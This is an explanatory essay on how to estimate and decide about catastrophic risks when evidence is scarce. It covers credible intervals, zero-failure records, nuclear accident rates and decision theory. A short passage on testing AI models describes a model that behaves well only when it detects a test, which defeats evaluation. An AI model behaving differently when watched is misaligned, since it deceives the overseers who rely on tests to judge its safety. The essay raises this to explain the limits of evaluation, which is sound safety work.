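# Interval and point estimates of catastrophic risk: what should decide when evidence is scarce

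## What do a point estimate and an interval say about a catastrophic risk?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do very great harm, such as a reactor meltdown, an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Analysts usually express such a risk as a probability, reported as either a point estimate or an interval. A point estimate is a single number, such as 1% per year, and an interval is a range, such as 0.01% to 5% per year. Insurers have millions of records of car accidents, so the interval for that risk is narrow and differs little from the point estimate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the range can span several factors of ten, and two analysts with the same point estimate may have very different ranges. Anyone deciding whether a costly safety measure is worthwhile then needs to know whether to consider the width of the range as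 well as the single number.

### Probability, frequency and ignorance

People have argued for two centuries over what a probability is. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the nuclear risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) proposed that the two main schools were talking about different things. One school meant frequency, which is how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined. The other meant degree of belief, a number that measures someone's state of knowledge. Kaplan and Garrick kept the word "probability" for this second meaning. An event that can happen only once has no record of how often it occurs, but people can still have a degree of belief that it will happen.

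To give such numbers a fixed meaning, Kaplan and Garrick used a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. They defined a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you have that a blind draw will produce number 632 or lower. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, turned the same idea into a test. You choose between two bets with the same prize. You win the first if a certain foreign leader falls by the end of the year, and the second if a marble drawn from an urn of 30 red and 70 black marbles is red. If you prefer the urn, you think the leader's fall is at most 30% likely. Your probability is the share of red marbles at which you no longer care which bet you get, however poor the evidence behind it.

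A degree of belief can reflect randomness in the world, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty, or a person's ignorance, which they call epistemic uncertainty. *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter on a coin that has already landed out of sight. People still answer "50–50", though grudgingly, even though no randomness remains. The practical difference is how far new information could move the estimate. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Gregory Lewis compares a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. He might say 50% to both, but a few seconds online would move the second answer to almost 0% or almost 100%.

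### A distribution over an unknown frequency

Most real hazards mix the two. Take a coin that may be bent. Kaplan and Garrick point out that one can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the answer is a single number. One can also ask what share of 10,000 tosses will come up heads, and since nobody knows that share, the honest answer is a curve that spreads belief over all its possible values. Such a curve is a second-order distribution: a probability distribution over the possible values of an unknown probability. Writing φ for the unknown frequency and p(φ) for the curve, the answer to the first question follows from the answer to the second:

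P(heads on the next toss) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The right-hand side is the mean of the curve, which is the average of the possible frequencies weighted by their plausibility. This mean is the probability to assign to a single occurrence. It is impossible to recover the curve from the mean alone, because many different curves have the same mean.

The curve changes as evidence comes in. The distribution before the evidence is the prior, and the distribution after it is the posterior. Bayes' theorem connects them: p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E), where φ is a candidate frequency and E is the evidence. Each candidate frequency becomes more or less plausible depending on how well it predicts the evidence. In Kaplan and Garrick's example of a turbine trip, an automatic shutdown of a power plant's turbine, the prior comes from general engineering knowledge and the records of similar plants, and the evidence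 is the plant's own operating history.

The unknown frequency is equally likely to be above or below the median. For rare events, the median can be far below the mean. Suppose an analyst's probability curve for the frequency is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 0.1% and a 90% chance that the frequency is between 0.01% and 1%. The mean is then about 0.27%, because the few high values raise the average much more than the many low ones reduce it. A report that gives "the best estimate" without saying whether it is the median or the mean can mislead readers by a factor of nearly three here, and by more if the curve is wider.

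The range in that example is a 90% credible interval, which means that, given the evidence and the prior, it contains the unknown quantity with 90% probability. Its width can be expressed as the difference between its ends in percentage points or as their ratio (here a factor of 100). The better-known confidence interval is defined by how often the method that produces it succeeds. Over many repetitions of the sampling, a method for computing 95% confidence intervals will produce ranges that cover the true value 95% of the time. That rate is not the probability that one particular range covers the true value. An analyst needs a prior to move from the method's success rate to a degree of belief about this one hazard.

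### Why an interval around a one-off probability looks odd

Many readers find an interval around a probability puzzling when the event can happen only once. A probability of 1% already expresses uncertainty about whether the catastrophe will occur, so an interval around it seems to count the same doubt twice. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues this with three cases: a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without revealing how. The probability of heads is 50% in each case, although we know far more in some cases than in others. Alexander concludes that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and shouldn't be expected to describe the amount of knowledge as well. He regards "meta-probabilities" as ill-defined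 outside toy situations.

Kaplan and Garrick met the same difficulty when clients asked how confident they were in a risk curve. Taken literally, they remark, the question becomes "How confident are you in your state of confidence?", which has no answer. They instead applied the interval to how often catastrophe would occur if the proposed course of action were run a great many times. That frequency would be a fact, but nobody knows it yet, so one can be uncertain about it as about any other fact. The degree of belief in the single event remains one number.

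This works well for turbines. It is harder to apply to a unique event, because someone has to decide what stays the same between the imagined runs. If analysts hold every atom fixed, the frequency may be 0 or 1, and if they let everything vary, little is left to be uncertain about except chance. In practice, they hold fixed some hypothesis about how the hazard works (the design has a flaw, or it has none) and let chance circumstances vary. An interval for a one-off catastrophe is therefore meaningful only relative to a list of such hypotheses. Lewis concedes that the line between the two sorts of uncertainty gets murky for real events such as famines, which is a reason to state the hypotheses. The interval is still informative, because someone who gives a 10% chance to a dangerous flaw knows something different from someone who is sure of a small, steady risk.

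### Three different ranges

The phrase "the range of estimates" can refer to any of three things, and reports on catastrophic risk often leave it unclear which.

The range may describe one person's uncertainty about a probability, as in the credible interval above.

An interval may also describe disagreement between experts. In spring 2011 American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to accounts collected by Friedman and Zeckhauser, the leader of the CIA team put the chance at 95%, the agency's deputy director of intelligence said 60%, many others were near 80%, and the lowest figure was 30 or 40%. President Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and settled on roughly 50/50. Each adviser had given a point estimate. The spread between the estimates reflected the advisers' different backgrounds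 and instructions (the lowest came from a team told to be sceptical), and did not measure how firmly any of them held a view.

A spread of this kind may also fail to contain the right answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe two analysts who both start from a 5% chance that a certain state will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. Someone who knew both facts would put the chance above 40%. If the two clues are independent of each other both when an attack is coming and when it is not, Bayes' theorem gives about 84%.

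Some disagreements may also persist as evidence accumulates. *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, a LessWrong post, contrasts asteroid strikes with disaster from AI. Astronomers share a model of orbits, so new observations bring their estimates closer together. People who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, and if rival theories predict everything seen so far equally well, past evidence cannot favour either. A commenter objected that there is plenty of evidence about algorithms, economics and geopolitics that bears on these theories, enough for an ideal reasoner to settle the matter. The post's argument does require the rival theories to fit the evidence equally well, and few pairs of detailed theories do. But even a weaker version of the argument gives reason not to expect expert ranges to narrow merely because time passes.

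The third kind of range concerns the size of the loss. An accident might kill a hundred people or a million, and that uncertainty is separate from uncertainty about whether the accident will happen. But the two can be linked. Suppose one hypothesis gives a 1% chance of losing 10 units, another gives a 3% chance of losing 30, and both are equally plausible. Multiplying the average probability (2%) by the average loss (20) gives an expected loss of 0.4 units. The correct value is 0.5, because the hypothesis with the higher probability also has the larger loss. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for this by using a joint distribution over frequency and damage.

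### A precise number and its resilience

Lewis argues against blurring a point estimate to "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" when a wide range is awkward to report. Rounding 12% to 10% introduces an error of a sixth into every later calculation and leaves the reader to guess how unsure the forecaster was. He cites research on forecasting tournaments in which sorting predictions into seven coarse bins made everyone less accurate. The best forecasters lost accuracy even when their predictions were rounded to the nearest 10%, though not to the nearest 5%. For ordinary forecasters, the loss from rounding to the nearest 10% was too small to detect, which Lewis attributes to the limits of the test. On that evidence, the reason to keep the last digit of their estimates is mainly one of principle.

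Lewis proposes giving the precise estimate together with its resilience, meaning how little it should move when new evidence arrives. A credible interval is enough when the true value will eventually be known. For values that never will be, such as the "right" probability of an election result, he suggests comparing oneself with a better estimator. A forecaster might put the probability of a famine at 12% and add that five more hours of work would typically shift the figure by 6 percentage points, or that the median of a panel of top forecasters would probably lie between 0 and 45%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Lewis's essay traces the idea to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1977 and notes that resilience depends on which evidence one has in mind, whether an hour's thought or everything learned over the next decade.

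Friedman and Zeckhauser make this precise by asking how far an estimate could shift within a stated period, a property they call responsiveness. In one of their hypothetical briefings, the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70%, and within a month there is a 35% chance of proof that he is there, a 15% chance of proof that he is not, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. In another, the chance is also 70%, but a month's study could move it only to 60% or 80%. In both, the average of the possible future estimates must be 70%, because an analyst who expected the number to rise should already have raised it.

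Resilience and width are different properties, though easily confused. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), a later paper by the same two researchers, gives the example of war between the United States and China by 2030. The evidence is thin and reasonable opinion varies widely, yet further study is unlikely to move anyone's estimate much in time to matter, so the estimate is both wide and resilient. The paper also reports an experiment in which 223 national security professionals judged proposals such as a hostage rescue. At a given probability of success, they supported action less when analysts disagreed or expected their assessment to change. Officials evidently respond to more than the point estimate, though the experiment doesn't show whether they should.

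### Two risks with the same mean

Deciding about a safety measure requires knowing the size of the possible losses as well as their probabilities. The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter for engineers, gives this as a common definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a small chance of disaster with a large chance of a nuisance, and they preferred to show decision-makers the whole family of curves. They also held that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the costs and benefits of the alternatives.

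Suppose a developer is about to release a product that could cause a catastrophe costing 100 units. A safety measure that removes the risk costs 2 units per release, so it breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 2/100, or 2%. In case A the developer knows that the risk per release is 1%, as a casino knows the odds of its roulette wheel. In case B there is a probability of 0.1 that the product has a hidden flaw. The risk per release is 10% with the flaw and zero without it, so the mean risk is also 1% (0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0).

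| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk per release | 1% | 1% |
| Median | 1% | 0 |
| Central 95% credible interval | 1% to 1% | 0 to 10% |
| Expected loss without the measure | 1 unit | 1 unit |

Both means lie below break-even, so a developer who goes by the mean will decline the measure in both cases. One who goes by the top of the interval will decline it in A but buy it in B, where the upper end is five times the break-even figure. The result also depends on which interval is used. In B, zero alone has a 90% probability, so the shortest 90% interval contains only zero and leaves out the one dangerous possibility. The resilience of B's 1% depends on what the developer can find out. If an inspection can reveal the flaw, the estimate will soon rise to 10% or fall to zero. If none can, it will stay at 1% until the release. Whether the developer should treat A and B alike is disputed.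 One argument in decision theory is that only the mean should count when the choice cannot wait, while others reply that a single probability is the wrong way to represent so little knowledge.

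## What can a record with few or no accidents tell us about the probability of one?

Suppose a developer has run a system 1,000 times without an accident. The observed accident rate is zero, but the risk need not be. A system that fails on average once in 5,000 runs has an 82% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing. Bayes' theorem turns the record into a posterior distribution over the unknown accident probability, but it requires a prior, and when the record contains no accidents, the choice of prior can affect the result more than the data do.

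### A thousand trials without a failure

Let p be the probability of failure per trial, and assume that p never changes and that the trials are independent. The probability of a particular sequence with r failures in n trials is then p^r (1 − p)^(n − r). Statisticians usually combine this with a beta distribution as the prior. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1), so multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the posterior is another beta distribution:

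Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with mean (a + r) / (a + b + n)

As Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) explain in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, someone with this prior reasons as if they had already seen a failures in a + b trials. With no failures in 1,000 real trials, the mean is a / (a + b + 1,000). Here are the results for three priors:

| Prior | Posterior | Mean | 95% upper bound |
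|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 1000.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | Beta(0.01, 1001) | 0.001% | 0.0003% |

The uniform prior treats every value of p as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Beta(0.01, 1) suits someone who expects near-perfection, because it gives an 87% probability, before any trial, that p is below one in a million.

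The means differ a hundredfold on the same data. A safety measure that breaks even at a risk of 0.02% would be worth buying under the uniform and Jeffreys priors, but not under Beta(0.01, 1). In the last row, the mean is three times the upper bound because nearly all of it comes from the 5% of the distribution above the bound. Replacing the mean with the upper bound to be cautious would therefore lower the risk estimate.

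More clean trials will not close the relative gap between the estimates. For large n the mean is roughly a/n, so the uniform prior's mean stays about 100 times that of Beta(0.01, 1) however long the record grows. A single failure would nearly close the gap: with one failure in 1,000 trials, the three means are 0.2%, 0.15% and 0.1%. Someone who started with Beta(0.01, 1), expecting near-perfection, would have raised their estimate a hundredfold after that one failure, so their low estimate was not at all resilient.

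Winkler and colleagues object to calling the standard priors "noninformative" in such cases. A symmetric prior gives a 50% probability that the risk is above one half, which is absurd for the side effect of a medicine. They prefer a prior based on existing knowledge. In their example, a contrast agent used in X-ray imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a hospital has given a new agent to 167 patients without a reaction. They choose a beta prior whose mean is the old agent's risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is less than five times the old one's. The posterior mean is then 0.022%.

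The data hardly justify this sevenfold fall, because an agent exactly as risky as the old one would produce 167 clean results 78% of the time. The fall comes mostly from the shape of the beta curve, which had to put most of its weight very near zero to match the two stated judgements. Even a carefully chosen prior can therefore include a strong assumption that the person who chose it did not intend.

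### The rule of three

Frequentist statisticians avoid the prior by asking how large p could be before a clean record became surprising. They find the p at which n clean trials would have only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who have done more than 30 operations of some kind without a particular complication.

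For 1,000 trials the rule gives 0.3%, the same as the upper bound from the uniform prior, but the rule's figure is the upper end of a confidence interval, not a credible interval. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, stress that the two have radically different meanings. A system with a failure rate above 0.3% would pass all 1,000 trials at most 5% of the time, but if nearly all the systems tested are that unreliable, most of those that pass will be too.

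The rule of three gives an upper limit, so it is a poor best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a point estimate in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which gives 0.04% for 1,000 trials without an accident. They apply it to a hospital where about 2 in 500 feeding-tube insertions had gone wrong. After the procedure changed, there were 125 insertions and none went wrong. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4% for the new risk, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.32%, which they take as a sign of improvement on the earlier 0.4%. But if the risk were still 0.4%, there would be about a 61% chance of all 125 insertions going well.

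An upper limit can also mislead when it is used in a further calculation. The daughter of one of Winkler's co-authors was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder depended on the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three's upper limit for that rate, 3 in 13,000, is supposedly conservative, but it implies only about a 2% chance that she was ill, compared with about 5% using the posterior mean of 1 in 14,000.

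For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived a similar limit in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with a particular prior representing ignorance and sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Civil aircraft must have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. To give even odds of a billion hours without failure from testing alone, an engineer would first have to observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. If nobody can test for that long, most of the confidence must come from the prior.

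### The worst prior consistent with stated beliefs

In the contrast-agent example, the statisticians stated two beliefs, and the beta formula determined the rest of their prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that this adds unjustified assumptions. Those assumptions would matter little if data were plentiful, but they still affect the estimate when the record contains no failures. Their alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini and others developed for safety-critical software. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with those beliefs, and reports the worst result.

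Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, work through the simplest case. An engineer is 99% confident that a protection system's probability of failing when needed is below 0.0005, and will say nothing more. The worst prior consistent with this puts 99% of the belief at exactly 0.0005 and the other 1% at certain failure. If y is the claimed limit and x is the doubt about it, the mean risk is

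y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

which here is about 0.0105. The 1% doubt contributes almost all of it. To treat the risk as 1 in 1,000, the engineer would need to be 99.91% confident that it was below 1 in 10,000.

Demands handled without failure lower the worst-case mean quickly. A system that is certain to fail cannot survive even one demand, so after some clean demands the worst prior gives the doubtful 1% a failure probability below 1, high enough to raise the mean but low enough that the system could plausibly have survived. After 50 clean demands the worst-case mean is 0.000573, and after 1,000 it is 0.000504. It can never fall below 0.0005, because the engineer has given no reason to believe the system is better than that. If the engineer can also defend a 50% probability that the system has no faults, the worst-case mean falls to 0.000189 after 1,000 clean demands.

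Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more evidence this caution requires. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be free of failures. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for a failure rate below one in a million, above one in 10,000, and in between, they need 46,861 failure-free demands in the worst case, about ten times as many.

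They also point out that this conservatism depends on the question, since the worst prior for one question is often not the worst for another. The method gives an upper limit on the mean, not the upper end of a credible interval. An assessor who uses it is still interested in the mean but refuses to rely on a prior they can't defend.

### One meltdown in 3,839 reactor-years

Nuclear power has a few accidents to learn from. For accidents that can happen at any time, analysts estimate a rate per year, using a gamma distribution instead of a beta. After N accidents in T years, a Gamma(a, b) prior becomes Gamma(a + N, b + T), with mean (a + N) / (b + T).

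Apostolakis (2014), then a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gave the figures for US reactors in *Beware of the Assumptions*. They had one core-damage accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in 3,839 reactor-years. He reports a mean accident rate of 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 5th percentile of 0.14 in 10,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 10,000. These figures fit a prior that adds nothing to the count of accidents or reactor-years, which makes the mean 1/3,839. A Jeffreys prior would add half an accident and raise the mean to 3.9 in 10,000.

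The same reactors have had no large early release of radioactivity. For that event, Apostolakis's range runs from 1.8 in a billion to 1.2 in 10,000, a factor of about 67,000, compared with 56 for core damage. With no accidents in the record, almost nothing except the prior rules out very low rates.

These calculations assume that the reactor-years are exchangeable, meaning that each year in the record is as informative about the next year as any other. Apostolakis thinks this is false. Four American presidents were assassinated in 211 years, which gives a risk of 1.9% a year, 48 times that of a firefighter, but he denies that a modern president faces this risk. Reactors have changed too, partly because of the accidents. Engineering models, which add up the ways a plant could fail, gave an average risk of 0.47 in 10,000 for 61 US reactors, about a fifth of the figure from the accident record.

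If old reactors differ from new ones, analysts have to decide which reactors and accidents to count. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) collects estimates that analysts published after the 2011 Fukushima accident, all based on worldwide accident statistics.

| Reactors | Accidents in the count | Core-damage rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
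| US reactors at inland sites | 6 worldwide, plus US near misses | 1 in 10,000 |
| All power reactors | 3, with Fukushima as one | 2 in 10,000 |
| All power reactors | 6, with Fukushima as three | 4 in 10,000 |
| All power reactors | 11, including questionable cases | 8 in 10,000 |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3, all at Fukushima | 2 in 1,000 |

The highest estimate is twenty times the lowest, but the 5th to 95th percentile range for the count of six accidents is only 2 to 7 in 10,000. That range accounts for chance in a small count but not for the choice of what to count, which matters more here. The choices behind the highest estimate are harder to defend than some others. It treats three meltdowns with a common cause as independent, and it singles out a type of reactor after an accident had drawn attention to it, which biases the rate upwards.

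The Commission's staff consider such statistics too coarse for formal decisions, though Siu and colleagues accept them as a useful outside check on the engineering models. The models need that check because their published ranges usually reflect uncertainty about inputs, such as component failure rates, but omit the possibility that the model itself is wrong and hazards outside its scope, such as sabotage.

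### When the calculation may be wrong

If a calculation gives a very small risk, a mistake in the calculation can be much more likely than the accident. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) developed this point in *Probing the Improbable*, using the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then:

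P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 1 in 10 million, which brings the total risk to about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation until it gave 1 in a trillion would change the total by almost nothing, because the risk from a possible flaw would stay the same.

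The 1 in 10,000 is the weak point, because someone has to estimate it with no record to go on. A flaw in the argument for safety is not evidence of danger, and the risk without the argument may be tiny for other reasons. But the formula does show that a second argument for safety would help if it shared no assumptions with the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are wrong might fall to one in a million. That requires the arguments to be truly independent, which is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions together improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

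### When a clean record teaches nothing

A clean record counts against a dangerous hypothesis only if the hypothesis made accidents likely. Bayes' theorem in terms of odds makes this plain:

posterior odds of danger = prior odds × P(clean record | danger) / P(clean record | safety)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. The earlier product had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would give each release a 10% risk of catastrophe. The probability of twenty clean releases is 0.9^20, or 12%, if the flaw exists, and 100% if it doesn't. After those releases, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to 1.3%, and the mean risk per release falls from 1% to 0.13%.

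Now suppose that the flaw does nothing until the product has a million users, and that all twenty releases had fewer. A clean record is then certain whether or not the flaw exists. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the twenty releases leave the probability of the flaw at 10%, and the first release to pass a million users has a mean risk of 1%.

In practice nobody knows which kind of flaw to expect. If the 10% is split equally between flaws that are active from the start and flaws that stay dormant, twenty clean releases reduce the probability of an active flaw from 5% to 0.6% and slightly raise that of a dormant one, to 5.2%. Most of the remaining risk then comes from dormant flaws, which the record could not test for.

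Evidence that cannot separate rival theories narrows the risk only to a wide range, which econometricians call partial identification. This much follows from Bayes' theorem. The LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* (February 2026) applies this to AI, where it takes the likelihood ratio between rival theories to be close to 1. The post calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks, given the evidence, all arrive at roughly the same figure.

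The post's main theorem assumes a ratio near 1 without showing that AI meets this condition. The author says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not outweigh the priors. That is true only for theories of danger that give a thousand safe years as high a probability as theories of safety do. If a theory gives a 1% chance of catastrophe each year once AI passes some level of ability, the probability of a thousand safe years beyond that level is about 1 in 23,000. But the probability of ten safe years is 90%, so they would be very weak evidence against the theory. The post's conclusion is therefore nearly right about such theories for decisions due within a decade.

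The author uses algorithmic information theory to argue that an average over many theories, even one steadied by moderate theories, depends on the programming language used to write them. Each extra bit needed to write a theory as a computer program halves its prior weight. A theory that is short in one language may be long in another, so changing the language can move weight from the dangerous theories to the safe ones. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits this shift. The author calls that length massive but doesn't estimate it, which matters because a ten-bit shift would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and a one-bit shift by a factor of two.

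The post also argues that new evidence can make the two sides disagree more. If an AI system finds many unknown security holes, one side sees abilities growing faster than control, while the other sees a warning that will bring regulation. But regulation will then either come or not, and the outcome will favour one side. The author cites a proof that rational people can disagree forever on the same evidence. The proof holds only if they give some of each other's mechanisms a probability of exactly zero, but the ideal reasoner in the rest of the post gives every computable theory some weight.

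The last of the stronger claims is about definitions. Whether humanity has permanently lost its potential depends on the whole infinite future, so no program that stops after a finite time can classify every possible future correctly. This is true, but forecasters can instead ask about an event with a deadline, such as the death of most people before 2100. That question misses some futures that matter, which causes an error no larger than the probability of those futures.

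The author's remedy is more persuasive than the claim that evidence can never settle the matter. Under it, rival camps would agree in advance on an observable event that would come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power by itself, and on how its appearance or absence should change their estimates. A US nuclear programme already does something similar by estimating how close each near miss came to core damage, and the inland-site estimate in the table above used this programme. Near misses are more common than accidents, so their frequency is easier to learn, although estimating how likely one is to become a catastrophe still takes judgement.

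### Testing AI models for rare failures

The same arithmetic limits what tests can establish about AI models, and heavy use makes the problem worse. A model that fails once in a million uses has a 99% chance of passing all of 10,000 tests. If people use it 100 million times, it will fail about 100 times. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues consider a target of one fatal accident per 10 billion miles. By the rule of three, demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. When they wrote in 2020, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven a little over 20 million miles.

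Much of the recent statistical work applies conservative Bayesian inference to self-driving cars, whose software relies on machine learning. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real danger, but many logs record only that a failure happened, not which kind. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor using such logs can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to be conservative.

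Even with better logs, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes wouldn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts would have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation, and the answer would depend on the simulation. The trials also may not be independent, since one hard stretch of road can produce several failures in a row. In the 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly affected the conservative results.

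The largest assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the difference between environments. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Suppose a car has a good record from winter driving and its developer wants to make a claim about its safety in summer. The assessor states a confidence that the failure probability is below some small level in each season, and a further confidence, φ, that summer is at least as safe as winter. Comparing the driving situations in the two seasons can inform φ. The method then finds the lowest posterior confidence in summer safety that is consistent with these stated confidences and the winter record. Without some such link, the seasons could be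 unrelated under the worst prior, and the winter record would then not raise confidence in summer safety.

A language model that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently in tests than in real use. A model that always behaves well would pass every test, and so would a model that behaves well only during tests. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore 1, even after a million tests. To tell them apart, a developer needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or other evidence, such as records of what the model does in real use.

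## Why would a decision that must be made now depend only on the mean?

A developer may have to decide today whether to release a model, even if its tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one and so leave a wide range of possible values for the risk. If the decision is final and the developer cannot learn more before making it, only the mean of the second-order distribution matters under standard decision theory. The proof relies on assumptions that many real decisions do not meet.

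### How the width drops out

For the product in cases A and B, a catastrophe causes a loss L of 100 units, the safety measure costs c = 2 units, and catastrophes occur at an unknown frequency φ per release.

A developer who knew φ would expect to lose φL without the measure and c with it, so buying it would bring an expected gain of φL − c. If φ were 10%, the gain would be 10 − 2 = 8 units. If φ were zero, the developer would waste 2 units. Since nobody knows φ, the developer averages the gain over its possible values, giving each the weight p(φ):

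∫ (φL − c) p(φ) dφ = L ∫ φ p(φ) dφ − c = L × mean − c

L and c are the same for every value of φ, so they move outside the integral. The integral that remains is the mean, and no other feature of the curve affects the result. The measure is worth buying if the mean exceeds c/L, which is 2% here.

In case A, where the risk is known to be 1%, the expected gain is 1 − 2 = −1 unit. In case B, there is a 10% chance of gaining 8 units and a 90% chance of losing 2, so the expected gain is also 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 unit. The developer should decline the measure in both cases. The width of the interval has no effect because the gain is linear in φ. Spreading the possible frequencies further apart around the same mean adds as much expected gain at the high end as it removes at the low end.

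Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, gives the same argument for any number of acts and outcomes. He multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of each outcome under it to get one joint distribution over pairs of hypothesis and outcome. Summing over the pairs in any order gives the same result, so the two-level calculation leads to the same act as the averaged probability.

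Kyburg considers the worry that this mixes a degree of belief with a frequency. His example is an even-money bet that the tenth roll of a possibly loaded die will be a two. The payoff depends only on whether that roll is a two, so the long-run frequency of twos matters only as a guide to what to believe about that roll.

He also notes that a bettor could exploit anyone whose probability differs from the average. Suppose the developer in case B takes the midpoint of the interval, 5%, as the probability of catastrophe. The developer would then pay the bettor 5 units for a ticket that pays 100 if the catastrophe happens. But the developer also gives the flaw a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 10% chance if the flaw exists. The bettor can therefore stake 1 unit with the developer on the flaw, collect 10 if it exists, and stake the 10 on catastrophe to collect 100. These bets cover the ticket because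 case B rules out a catastrophe without the flaw, so the bettor gains 4 units whatever happens. The argument assumes that the developer will take either side of a bet at a single price, which some theories of belief under ignorance reject.

### Why the mean and not the median

In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) addressed the question through decision analysis, using nuclear plant failures as his example. He defined a "definitive number" as a number that, if you knew it, you would assign as the event's probability. Being uncertain about a probability then means being uncertain about that number. He concluded that the probability of a single occurrence must be the mean of the number's distribution, not the median, and that anyone who has to decide without further information must also use the mean.

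Deciding by the median can go wrong, as Case B shows. The median risk is zero when the flaw has a 10% chance of existing, and it would still be zero if that chance were 49%. At 49%, the mean risk would be 4.9%, more than twice the break-even probability, but a developer who went by the median would decline the measure.

Medians also do not add up across hazards. Suppose the developer has ten such products, each with an independent 10% chance of a flaw. The ten medians sum to zero, although there is a 65% chance that at least one product is flawed. The means do add up, so releasing each product once has an expected loss of 10 units. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* takes the same view of earthquake estimates, arguing that a decision-maker who needs a single figure for the hazard should always prefer the mean to a percentile.

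Machine learning engineers mostly follow this rule too. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) observes that even models with second-order beliefs typically average them into a single predictive distribution to make a decision.

### Is the width worth working out?

Official guidance on risks from terrorism to pollution urges analysts to quantify their uncertainty about probabilities so that officials can make better decisions. In *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?*, Cox, Brown and Pollock (2008) argued that this work often has no value of information, meaning that it brings no expected gain to the person choosing. They concluded that uncertainty about the probabilities is not worth characterising when someone must take final action on the information available now.

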